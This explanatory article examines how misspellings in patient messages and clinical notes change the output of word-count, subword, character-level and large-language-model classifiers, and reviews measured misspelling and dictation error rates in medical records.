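# How misspellings in medical records affect clinical text classifiers and diagnosis-support systems

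## How a clinical text classifier reads a misspelt word

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a label to medical text, such as a diagnosis, a billing code, an urgency level or a sentiment. The text is usually a message from a patient or a clinical note, the free-text part of a medical record where doctors and nurses write their findings and plans. Both contain misspellings. A clinician reads "diabtes" as "diabetes", but the misspelling may change the label a classifier assigns. Whether it does depends mostly on how the program turns letters into numbers and on what else the text contains.

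Medical records also hold coded data, which a computer can use directly, but the codes leave out a great deal, including the clinicians' reasoning, which is in the notes. *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission and Mortality*, a 2015 study, describes diagnostic and billing codes as giving a limited view of a patient's condition.

A diagnosis classifier might take a cardiology note and label the patient as having heart failure or not. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes on Chronic Diseases*, a 2019 review, lists several programs that pick out the signs and symptoms of heart failure from records. In *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Documentation to Assess Functional Status*, a study of 34,070 patients, Adejumo, Thangaraj and colleagues (2024) used deep-learning models to extract from notes how far heart failure limited a patient's activity.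 A billing-code classifier, given a discharge summary about an inflamed appendix, proposes the code for appendicitis. An urgency classifier sorts incoming messages by urgency. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard, and the tools had to find those.

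Sentiment classifiers label the tone of a text as positive or negative. In medicine, most of the work concerns what patients think of their care. *The Use of Natural Language Processing to Interpret Unstructured Patient Feedback* (Feizollah, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies, 32 of which used sentiment analysis. Researchers had used it, for example, to relate patients' opinions to a doctor's age or location and to follow changes in mood through the COVID-19 pandemic. The review found little evidence of use in clinical settings. An earlier review, *Sentiment Analysis in Health and Well-Being* (2020), adds two uses where a wrong label would matter much more: watching social media for unknown side effects of drugs, and telling suicidal posts from others. The 2015 discharge-note study applied sentiment analysis to clinicians' own writing and found an association between the tone of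 a note and the patient's risk of readmission and death.

A diagnosis-support system gives clinicians or patients a likely diagnosis, an urgency level or a next step, and it may contain a clinical text classifier. For example, if a patient writes that her chest has felt tight since breakfast, the classifier might label the message a possible cardiac emergency, and the system might then advise her to call an ambulance. A misspelling that changes the label can also change the advice.

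### Kinds of misspelling

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a misspelling, according to Sperduti and Moreo's survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). For software, the most important distinction is between non-word and real-word errors. A non-word error produces a string that is not a word, while a real-word error produces a different word that does exist. *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Consumer-Generated Content on Health Care* gives the examples of "plls" for "pills", which no dictionary contains, and "tree pills" for "three pills", which passes any dictionary check. Real-word errors can't be spotted by looking at the word alone, so *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition* calls them "context-sensitive". In a medical record, changing one letter can turn "ileum", part of the small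 intestine, into "ilium", a bone of the pelvis.

Four typing errors account for most misspellings. In "dyspnea", the medical word for shortness of breath, an insertion adds a letter ("dysppnea"), an omission drops one ("dyspna"), a transposition swaps two neighbours ("dypsnea"), and a wrong letter replaces one ("dyspmea", from the key next to N). Workman, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*, sorted 259 misspellings from US Veterans Health Administration notes into these four types and a fifth for mixed errors, which held only 12. "Sucidal", from an emergency department note, is an omission, and "appetitie" is an insertion. Researchers who create artificial errors tend to use the same four types. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025), for instance, injects them into questions for medical AI models that handle both text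 and images.

### Word counts with a fixed vocabulary

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The type of token largely determines how a misspelling can affect the model.

The oldest design still in use counts whole words. During training the program draws up a vocabulary, a fixed list of words, and gives each one a numbered slot. A new note then becomes a row of numbers, one per slot. In the usual version, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), the number in a slot is

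weight = (count of the word in the note) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of training notes and n is the number of those that contain the word. "Patient" turns up in nearly every note, so its weight is close to zero. "Orthopnea", breathlessness when lying flat, is rare and weighs a lot.

If a clinician types "dyspmea", the program drops it as an out-of-vocabulary word because the vocabulary has no slot for it. The slot for "dyspnea" holds zero, as if the note had never mentioned breathing. Many vocabularies also list pairs of neighbouring words, and the program drops every pair that includes the misspelt word. A real-word error does more damage because the program adds the count to another word's slot, so the model loses a true piece of evidence and gains a false one. Because the vocabulary comes from real text, including its misspellings, an error that is common enough in the training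 notes can get its own slot, and the model can learn what it means as it would for any other word.

An invented heart-failure classifier illustrates how losing a word changes the output. It uses logistic regression and checks only whether certain words are present. It starts from a fixed value, the bias, of −1.5 and adds 1.8 if the note contains "dyspnea", 1.4 for "orthopnea" and 0.6 for "edema" (swelling caused by fluid). The sum z is the log-odds of heart failure, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts to a probability. The classifier assigns the label "heart failure" when the probability is at least 0.5. A note with all three words spelt correctly gives z = −1.5 + 1.8 + 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.3, or a probability of 0.91.

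| Misspelt words (invented example) | Log-odds | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3 | 0.91 | heart failure |
| edema | 1.7 | 0.85 | heart failure |
| dyspnea | 0.5 | 0.62 | heart failure |
| orthopnea and edema | 0.3 | 0.57 | heart failure |
| dyspnea and edema | −0.1 | 0.48 | no heart failure |
| dyspnea and orthopnea | −0.9 | 0.29 | no heart failure |

Misspelling "dyspnea" lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.62, which doesn't change the label. Misspelling "orthopnea" as well lowers it to 0.29, and the label flips. The first error reduces the log-odds more than the second (by about 1.8, compared with 1.4), but someone who saw only the labels would conclude that the first was harmless and the second was to blame. The number of errors is also a poor guide to whether the label will flip, since two misspellings flip it in some combinations but not in another.

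Researchers still use word-count models, though they are old. Basu and colleagues tested one, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, in the same trial as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used it as the high-sensitivity classifier in one of their screening policies.

### Subword models such as BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many clinical classifiers build on, can split an unfamiliar word into pieces instead of dropping it. Its vocabulary consists of about 30,000 wordpieces, which are whole words or fragments. If a word is not in the vocabulary, the tokenizer, called WordPiece, takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on to the end. Each piece has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learned in training. Further layers adjust these numbers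 based on the other pieces in the text, and a final layer turns the result into a label.

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, showed how WordPiece handles a typing error. "Nature" is a single token, but "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". None of these pieces is related to nature, and BERT never uses the embedding of "nature". They also tried a tokenizer that splits only at spaces, so that BERT received one "unknown" symbol for every misspelt word. When 5% of characters were replaced, the score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with WordPiece and from 0.69 to 0.59 with whole words. The comparison puts whole words at a disadvantage because Kumar and colleagues did not retrain BERT from scratch for the new tokenizer, but it provides no evidence that the unknown symbol works better than the wrong pieces.

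A misspelt word causes trouble because the model splits it into a sequence of pieces it has rarely or never seen. The splitting itself can't fully explain the problem, because BERT's general vocabulary also splits correctly spelt medical words. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "paracetamol", which becomes "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol". *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) gives "appendicitis", which becomes "app", "end", "icit" and "is", losing the ending "-itis" that marks an inflammation. Such splits seem to do little harm when the word is spelt correctly, since a model that meets the same pieces in the same order thousands of times can learn what they mean together. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) reports that a model which cuts "abdominopelvic" into five odd pieces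 still places it close to "midpelvic" and "sacropelvic".

*Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models* (Benamar, Grouin and colleagues, 2022) measured how similarly two French relatives of BERT represent a misspelt word and its correct form. The researchers took 100 misspelt words from digitised medical texts of 1887 to 1900, such as "injoction" for "injection", and compared each model's numbers for the two spellings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The averages were 0.39 and 0.37. These were scanning errors rather than typing errors, and the models were general ones, so the figures may not carry over to a modern clinical model. In a set of customer emails, "dcordialement" and "ccordialement" (for "cordialement", cordially) split at the same points and differed only in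 the first piece, yet one was consistently closer to the correct word than the other. Benamar and colleagues concluded that the effect of a small misspelling cannot be predicted from its form.

However, *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) cites a BERT-based program for extracting patients' traits and symptoms that recognised misspelt clinical terms that earlier tools had missed, and attributes this to the combination of subword tokens and context. The two findings are compatible, because splitting a word into the wrong pieces gives BERT a poor initial representation of it, which the later layers can partly correct.

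### "Headche" at Kaiser Permanente

*Evaluating robustness of language models for chief complaint extraction from patient-generated text* (Valmianski, Goodwin and colleagues, 2019) compared word counts with BERT on medical text containing misspellings. The researchers worked at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health-care provider. Patients booking an appointment online had typed a reason for the visit, in at most 50 characters, and a nurse had later recorded the chief complaint from a standard list. The classifiers had to predict which of 795 complaints the nurse chose. The word-count model, TF-IDF, used a fixed list of the 50,000 most common words and word pairs.

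The study ends with a few misspelt entries and each model's top prediction for them. The first entry describes a patient who has had a "headche" for two days.

| Misspelt word | Meant | BERT model | TF-IDF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| headche | headache | HEADACHE | COUGH |
| visaon | vision | EYE PROBLEM | COUGH |
| stomic (pain) | stomach | ABDOMINAL PAIN | BACK PAIN |
| dizzzy | dizzy | DIZZY | COUGH |
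| brethe | breathe | SHORTNESS OF BREATH | COUGH |

Misspelling "headache" as "headche" removed the only informative word from the TF-IDF model's input, so the model defaulted to complaints that are common overall, such as cough. The invented heart-failure classifier similarly defaults to its bias. In "stomic pain", the model could still use the word "pain", so it predicted a common complaint that includes pain.

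These examples prove little. The experimenters wrote the entries themselves instead of collecting them from patients. They also wrote some correctly spelt entries, and the TF-IDF model did badly on those too, giving COUGH for a patient who couldn't get enough oxygen and for one who felt wobbly. So the model gave COUGH for unfamiliar wording in general, whether or not it was misspelt.

The results were different on real misspellings. Valmianski and colleagues tested the models on 245 entries by actual patients that each contained at least one clear misspelling. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks the right complaints above the wrong ones (higher is better). TF-IDF scored 0.2733 and the best BERT model 0.2579, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). On the whole test set they scored 0.3878 and 0.3597, so both models did worse on the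 misspelt entries, by about the same amount. Part of the reason may be that patients make the same errors as one another, so the most common ones were already among the 50,000 listed terms. The models date from 2019 and the result can't be applied to current ones, but it is a reason not to judge a design by a few striking examples.

### Models that work from characters

A third design has no vocabulary of words and pieces. CharacterBERT, by El Boukkouri and colleagues, keeps most of BERT but replaces the first step. It splits each word into characters, up to 50, and looks up 16 numbers for each one. Small pattern detectors, called filters, then slide along the word, each covering a stretch of one to seven characters. For each filter, the model keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the word. It joins these responses and compresses them into a list of 768 numbers, the same size that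 BERT uses for a wordpiece.

No word is out of vocabulary under this scheme, and a misspelt word keeps some of its original letter sequences. "Dyspnea" contains five three-letter stretches: dys, ysp, spn, pne and nea. The misspelling "dyspmea" keeps the first two. A filter that responded most strongly to "dys" will usually give the same response to the misspelling, but one that responded most strongly to "pne" will not. The protection is therefore partial. It is weaker for long filters, because a changed letter falls inside more of their stretches, and half of CharacterBERT's 2,048 filters span seven characters.

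### Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. To use one as a classifier, a hospital sends it the note with an instruction such as "state whether this patient has heart failure", and the model writes out the label. Most LLMs cut text into subwords much as BERT does, so they also split a misspelt word into different subwords from the correct spelling. LLMs and BERT differ in how much they correct for this in later processing.

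In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for where language models repair typos internally. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that each model got right, then inserted one random letter or digit into an important word, so that "young" might become "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". Larger models repaired more of these typos. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, to 0.93 in the 9B version and to 0.95 in the 27B version.

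Next they searched for neurons, individual units in the network, that became more active on misspelt input. To check that the neurons were responding to the error and not just to the extra tokens, they also tested correctly spelt words cut into the same number of pieces. Neurons in the early and late layers seemed to use the neighbouring pieces, and neurons in the middle layers the wider sentence. Switching off the most typo-sensitive 0.5% of neurons in the 2B model reduced its accuracy on misspelt definitions from 0.86 to 0.73, whereas switching off a random 0.5% made no real difference. Switching off the typo-sensitive neurons also reduced accuracy on correctly spelt definitions, from 1.00 to 0.84. An LLM apparently processes misspelt words with the same mechanism that assembles ordinary words from pieces, rather than with a separate spell-checker.

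In a related experiment, *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fed correctly spelt questions to models one character at a time and checked whether the original tokens reappeared in the models' internal numbers. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma 2 9B recovered up to 97% of the tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers erased the recovered words from the early layers, which shows that the models were relying on them. Recovery doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy loss, though, because Qwen 2.5 7B recovered only 54% of the tokens and lost only 2.3 points. The experiment shows that LLMs can rebuild a word from unfamiliar pieces, but since every letter was correct, it doesn't test whether they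 can also identify the intended word when it is misspelt.

Both of these studies used small, openly available models on non-medical text. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a newer, medical system that turns a clinician's question into a search of a table of clinical trials. When the researchers rewrote the questions with brand names, disease abbreviations or drug-class shorthand, or in lower case, the share of exactly correct answers barely changed, falling by at most 0.3 points and rising by at most 1.3. When they mistyped a clinical term instead, that share fell by 5.9 points. A misspelling probably harms a table search more than it harms classification, because the term has to match a stored value, but the results suggest that misspelt medical terms are still a harder problem for these systems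 than unusual wording.

### What the surrounding words can repair

In all four designs, much of the protection against misspellings comes from the rest of the text, in two ways. The simpler is redundancy. If a note says "dyspnea" twice and the clinician misspells it once, a classifier that only checks for the word's presence loses nothing. Other words can also provide enough evidence. Suppose the invented heart-failure classifier also adds 1.2 for "furosemide", a drug that removes excess fluid. With "dyspnea" and "orthopnea" both misspelt, the log-odds would be 0.3 instead of −0.9, and the label would stay the same. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 experiment in which word-count classifiers sorted news stories and newsgroup posts by topic, and accuracy fell less than expected with errors in up to 40% of the words. The experimenters' explanation was that most of the damaged words had carried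 little information, and that plenty of informative patterns remained.

Only models that process words in context, such as BERT and LLMs, can also use the surrounding words to interpret a misspelling. For example, "worse when lying flat, relieved by sitting up" narrows down what "orthpnea" can be, and the model can shift the numbers that represent the pieces of the misspelt word towards those for "orthopnea". A word-count model cannot do this because it treats each word separately.

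The damage depends heavily on which word is misspelt. *Adv-BERT* (2020) shows this with a BERT model that judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The model's accuracy was 92.9% on clean text. It fell to 91.7% with one typo in the least informative word of each sentence, 86.1% with one in a random word, and 69.0% with one in the most informative word. Even ten typos in the least informative words did less harm (83.9%) than two in random words (80.6%). A random-error test, which places misspellings without regard to the model's weaknesses, can therefore give very different results from a worst-case test, which searches for the misspellings that damage the same model's output most.

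Context fails when there is too little of it. The median entry at Kaiser Permanente was seven words long, or five after the software removed words like "the" and "for". If a patient writes only "bad headche", the classifier has no other text to use. Context can also fail in a long note if the error produces a word that fits. "No chest pain" and "now chest pain" differ by one keystroke, a hurried clinician might write either, and the rest of the note may be consistent with both, so a human reader could also misinterpret it.

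### Flip rate and accuracy change

To test how misspellings affect a classifier, researchers make a small, deliberate change to a text, called a perturbation, and run the classifier on both versions. Two common measures can give opposite impressions of the same experiment. Accuracy change is the difference in the share of correct labels before and after the perturbation. Flip rate is the share of texts whose label changes, whether or not the first label was right.

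Suppose that perturbing the spelling in 1,000 notes changes 40 labels from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only (40 − 35)/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points, but the flip rate is (40 + 35)/1,000, or 7.5%, so about one note in thirteen got a different label because of spelling. If the classifier has more than two labels, some notes may move from one wrong label to another, which raises the flip rate without changing accuracy. The flip rate is always at least as large as the change in accuracy, and it can be much larger.

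Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that new errors and new corrections often cancel out when LLMs are compressed to save memory. They did not study misspellings, but the same arithmetic applies. Accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. They attribute this to the margin between a model's first and second choices. When the margin is thin, a slight disturbance can swap the two, and margins are thinner on average where the original model was wrong. In one 70-billion-parameter model, compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Because wrong answers are fewer but less stable, the numbers of flips in each direction are roughly equal. Misspellings would probably have a similar effect, with most flips among notes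 that were already close calls.

Accuracy has another weakness when the condition is rare, as hazards were in the Medicaid messages. Studies then tend to report precision (how many of the flagged items are right), recall (how many of the true items the classifier finds, also known as sensitivity) and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

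In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure. The classifier flags 100 patients and is right about 80 of them, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, and accuracy is 96%. Misspellings then make it miss 20 of the 80 cases it had correctly identified. Accuracy falls only to 94% and the flip rate is 2%, but recall falls to 0.60 and F1 to 0.67 because the classifier now misses 40 patients with heart failure instead of 20.

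## How common misspellings are in medical records, and why

Published error rates for medical records range from less than one word in 200 to about one in ten. Some of this variation is real, because people write under different conditions in a pathology laboratory and an emergency department, but much of it comes from differences in how researchers counted errors.

### Counts from typed notes

In *Noise in Brazilian Clinical Anamnesis*, Carvalho, Oliveira and colleagues examined 8,411 anamneses (patient histories written by clinicians) from Brazilian hospitals, averaging 76 tokens each. A program compared all 640,477 tokens with a Portuguese dictionary, to which the researchers had added 2,582 medical terms. It classed 6,503 tokens (1.02%) as typos and 62,543 (9.77%) as abbreviations.

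In the study, 91.55% of the records contained at least one "noisy" token, but most of these tokens were abbreviations, such as "BEG" for "bom estado geral" (good general condition). There were only 6,503 typos, so at most 77% of the records can have contained one, and the true share is surely lower because some records had several.

Even the 1.02% depends on choices that another team might have made differently. Brazilian clinicians often leave out accents, typing "saude" for "saúde" (health), and Carvalho and colleagues did not count this as an error. But their ten most common "typos" include "expansib", a shortened word, and "normo", a prefix. A dictionary check also can't find real-word errors, so the count leaves them out.

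Uddin and Dalianis report a much higher figure in *Detection of Spelling Errors in Swedish Clinical Text*. Their program checked the 151,924 words in 100 patient records against seven word lists and flagged 12% as misspelt. A Swedish speaker then read the 1,000 most frequent flagged words and found that many were correct. Swedish joins words into long compounds, so a dictionary may well lack correct ones such as "diuretikabehandling" (treatment with diuretics). Removing the correct words lowered the rate to 7.6%. The true rate may be lower still, because the researchers report 7,391 remaining errors, which is 4.9% of 151,924.

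A study of Australian aged-care notes found a misspelling rate of 8%, and Uddin and Dalianis also cite a rate of 10% for French patient records. For comparison, they reproduce earlier estimates of at most 0.44% for newspapers, 0.8% for web pages and 5 to 6% for typed conversations. If the higher clinical figures are right, doctors and nurses misspell words in their notes roughly as often as people do in typed conversations.

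### Why the rates are hard to compare

Studies also measure misspellings in different units. In introducing their work on US veterans' notes, Workman and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that misspellings make up 5% of all content in some clinical text and over 17% in one domain. The second figure comes from a study of prescriptions for diabetes drugs, which Becker's Hospital Review summarised in *Study: E-Medication Orders Frequently Unstructured*. Clinicians had entered 9.3% of the orders as free text instead of choosing from a menu, and 17.4% of those free-text orders contained a misspelling. The figure is therefore a share of free-text orders, not of words. If the menu orders contained no misspellings, about 1.6% of all orders contained one.

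*MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition* later combined the two figures into one range, citing the same two studies for the statement that errors make up "approximately 5–17% of the total data", as if both had measured the same thing. Another often-quoted figure, also a rate per entry, is that up to one in six entries in electronic drug information systems misspells a generic drug name. It appears in *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs*.

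Rates per note are higher again, and they depend on length. If every word has a 1% chance of being misspelt, independently of the others, the probability that a note of n words contains at least one misspelling is

1 − 0.99^n.

If each word independently has a 1% chance of being misspelled, a 76-word note, the Brazilian average, has a 53% chance of containing at least one error, and a 500-word note has a chance of over 99%. Two hospitals whose staff spell equally well could therefore report very different shares of notes with errors because one writes longer notes.

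### Which misspellings occur

Workman and colleagues studied the ways clinicians misspell words, rather than how often they do. They took 50,000 surgical pathology notes and 26,786 emergency department notes from the Veterans Health Administration and listed the 1,000 most common words in each set, leaving out function words and very short ones. For each listed word, they used a program called Word2Vec to find up to 1,000 others that appeared in similar contexts. They kept those that were missing from a medical lexicon and differed from the listed word by one to three letters. Three of the researchers then judged whether each remaining word was a misspelling of the listed word, and about nine in ten were.

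| Type of error | Surgical pathology notes | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 25 (52%) | 103 (49%) |
| Insertion | 10 (21%) | 32 (15%) |
| Transposition | 8 (17%) | 40 (19%) |
| Wrong letter | 2 (4%) | 27 (13%) |
| Mixed | 3 (6%) | 9 (4%) |
| Total | 48 | 211 |

Omitted letters account for about half of the misspellings in both settings. The totals do not measure how common misspellings are, because each misspelt form counts once, however often clinicians typed it. The method excluded forms that occurred fewer than five times and searched only for variants of common words, so it could not find misspelt names of rare diseases. A single common word could also add many forms to the total; the emergency notes contained eight misspellings of "presents".

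*Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of English and Dutch Clinical Free-Text* (2017) leaves out frequent misspellings. To build a test set with little effort, the researchers looked only at strings that occurred five times or fewer and were missing from their lexicon. The English set has 357 different misspellings in 873 contexts from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that is a standard source of English clinical text for training and testing models. The Dutch set has 359 in 490 contexts from Antwerp University Hospital. The researchers acknowledged the omission and said they couldn't tell how misleading it was, because the frequency of misspellings in MIMIC-III was unknown.

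The largest collection of misspelt forms comes from Australian general practice. *Term-BLAST-like alignment tool for concept recognition in noisy clinical texts* (Groza, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 51,337 distinct misspellings in 2.69 million notes by 22 doctors. The notes contained 4,769 words from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for signs and abnormalities, and 3,858 of these (81%) also appeared in at least one misspelt form. A classifier used on an archive this large is therefore likely to meet misspellings of most clinical terms it relies on, though the study doesn't show how often. One researcher made all the final judgements about which forms were plausible typos, so the totals are approximate.

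Most misspellings are rare. In the Brazilian records, the ten most common typos made up only 8.6% of all typos, while the ten most common abbreviations made up 43% of all abbreviations. The 6,503 typos took 3,110 different forms, so each form occurred about twice on average. A word-count classifier trained on these notes could therefore learn the common abbreviations but few of the misspellings.

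### Patients compared with clinicians

Patients seem to misspell medical words more often than clinicians do. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* (Park, Hartzler and colleagues, 2015) cites, without giving numbers, earlier research that found a significantly higher rate among patients. The 9,657 posts it studied from an online cancer community contained typing errors such as "docotor" and words that people had apparently spelt by ear, such as "byopsi" and "methastasis". Words spelt by ear may be harder for software to handle, because a writer who doesn't know the word can get several letters wrong at once and repeat the same error every time.

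Most misspellings in patients' writing may not involve medical words. *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Consumer-Generated Content on Health Care* describes a program that detected 271 errors in health-related posts. Only 58 of them (21%) had a misspelling or correction that matched a term in the medical vocabularies the researchers used. The rest were errors such as "tooj" for "took", which would rarely matter to a classifier looking for symptoms. The count includes only errors the program detected, and a program may well miss a larger share of medical errors than of everyday ones.

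### Causes of errors in typed notes

Researchers usually blame misspellings in medical records on time pressure. Uddin and Dalianis add that the clinicians had no spelling or grammar checker, and that most notes are read only by other clinicians, so nobody polishes them as they would a newspaper article. The best evidence for time pressure is indirect. Workman and colleagues found over four times as many misspelt forms in emergency notes as in pathology notes, even though they had only about half as many emergency notes. They suggest that working conditions may explain the gap, but they did not measure workload, and the two kinds of notes also differ in subject and vocabulary.

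Long and unfamiliar terms also cause errors. Brazilian clinicians wrote "blumbuergue" for Blumberg's sign, a test for inflammation in the abdomen, and "menigea" for "meníngea". Drug names are particularly difficult, as *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) found in records from US nursing homes. Examples include "simethacone" for simethicone, a remedy for gas, and "Zorfan" for the anti-nausea drug Zofran. The first looks like a phonetic guess and the second like a typing slip. Annotators marked 907 of 4,000 sampled entries as misspelt or non-standard, but the researchers had deliberately drawn many rare names, so this figure can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

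The way people enter drug names makes this worse. Most names in the nursing-home database came from software vendors' standard lists, and staff used free text mainly for less common drugs. The names they typed by hand were therefore often the ones they knew least well. Free-text fields had the same weakness in the diabetes study. In that study, 92 drug-interaction warnings also failed to appear because clinicians had typed orders instead of selecting them, which would have happened even with perfect spelling.

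Some record systems now have a spell checker, which should reduce misspellings. PCC, a US company that makes record software, says its product underlines misspelt words in every free-text field and includes a medical dictionary. But such dictionaries go out of date. Lu and colleagues point out that a checker will flag the correct name of a new drug as an error, and staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore real errors.

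Scanning adds errors that typists wouldn't make. Software that converts page images into text can misread a letter as another of similar shape, as in "injoction" in the nineteenth-century French medical texts described earlier. These errors depend on the print and the scanner, so a hospital that digitises its old paper files may have different patterns of misspellings in its archive and its new notes.

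Copying can spread a single error through a patient's whole record. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Clinicians Copy and Paste About Half of Text in EHR Progress Notes*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco analysed 23,630 progress notes by 460 clinicians and found that clinicians had typed only 18% of a typical note, while the rest was copied or imported. The National Academy of Medicine's *Characterizing the source of text in electronic health record progress notes* warns that this increases the risk of including inaccurate text. Copying and importing also distort error counts. A copied misspelling is counted again in every later note, while imported text, such as a list of test results, may contain no typing errors and so lowers the error rate. If 1% of the words in a typical note were misspelt, all of them in the typed 18%, the clinician would have misspelt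 about one typed word in 18.

Writing in a second language is another plausible cause, but there is little evidence for it. Neither Workman and colleagues nor Carvalho and colleagues separated the writers by first language, so their counts can't show whether second-language writers misspell more often.

### Dictated notes

Many clinicians dictate their notes instead of typing them. The most detailed count of errors in dictated notes is *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). It covers 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with three versions of the note: the speech-recognition software's output, the version a professional transcriptionist had edited, and the final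 version the physician had reviewed and signed. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning that the errors could plausibly change how someone reads the note and so affect the patient's care, the billing or a lawsuit.

| Version | Errors per 100 words | Share of errors that were clinically significant | Notes with a clinically significant error | Errors in the 75 discharge summaries |
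|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 5.7% | 63.6% | 3,892 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 8.9% | 14.7% | 195 |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 6.4% | 7.8% | 163 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the transcriptionists. In discharge summaries, they reduced the rate from 9.1 errors per 100 words to 0.5, and physicians then reduced it to 0.4. Across all 217 notes, the transcriptionists removed about 94% of errors but only 91% of the clinically significant ones, so significant errors made up a larger share of those that remained. The number of significant errors still fell from 468 to 41 after transcription, and to 21 in the signed notes.

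Errors were also concentrated in certain notes. The signed notes contained an average of 1.5 errors, but 58% had none. If the errors had been spread at random, fewer than a third of the notes would have had none. Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks that a transcriptionist had left for an inaudible word, so some physicians apparently signed without reading closely.

Few of these errors were misspellings. Missing words were the most common type in the signed notes (133 of 328 errors), followed by added words (81). Zhou and colleagues counted spelling errors together with several other kinds, such as wrong prefixes and suffixes, and found 28 in total. The signed notes therefore contained at most about one misspelling per 3,900 words, far below any of the rates for typed records.

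*NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019) explains that speech-recognition software can't output a word that is not in its dictionary. When it mishears, it writes a different, correctly spelt word, which an ordinary spell checker doesn't flag. "Facial hypomimia", a loss of facial expression, became "facial Miami". In a note about a patient with bipolar disorder, "lithium" became "lasix", a drug that removes excess fluid. A careful reader would notice the first error, but the second looks wrong only to someone who knows the diagnosis. One signed note in the 2018 study listed a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass".

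Dictation also produces more errors overall until someone corrects them. Zhou and colleagues compare the 7.4 errors per 100 words in their raw dictated output with 0.45 in typed notes from an earlier study of theirs. The difference was proportionally larger in *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, for which Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022) asked 70 nurses in Iran to write admission notes by hand and dictate them with two Persian speech-recognition programs. The handwritten notes averaged 0.04 errors each, and the dictated ones 6.8 with one program and 4.6 with the other. After the nurses corrected their dictated notes, the averages fell to 0.35 and 0.12. The programs were not designed for medicine, which partly explains the errors in the uncorrected notes.

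The Iranian result suggests that clinicians can correct dictated text without a transcriptionist when asked, but it is less certain that they do so on a normal working day. By 2019, physicians at both American hospital groups mostly dictated straight into the record and edited the text themselves, so the usual process no longer included the transcriptionist's review, which had removed 94% of the errors.

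### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and writes a summary for the patient's record. It can transcribe a word incorrectly or misrepresent a correct transcript in the summary. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into these tools after patients reported errors in their records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes several cases in which patients noticed errors that staff had missed. One patient, who was also a health professional, found an incorrect diagnosis. Staff eventually corrected it and told the patient that it was "a typo".

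*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a news report by Stanciuc (2026), describes more of the cases that Healthwatch collected. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the result was recorded as demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Stanciuc reports that the English health service uses 27 different AI scribes.

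This evidence does not establish an error rate. Healthwatch's 44 stories came from people who chose to write in, and the poll it commissioned of 4,039 adults measured opinions and awareness, not errors. One of the stories was about a letter that was more accurate than usual. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do in their own notes. It also reports that patients worry scribes may do worse with regional accents, speech difficulties and people whose first language is not English, so second-language speakers could affect a record's accuracy even when they don't write it.

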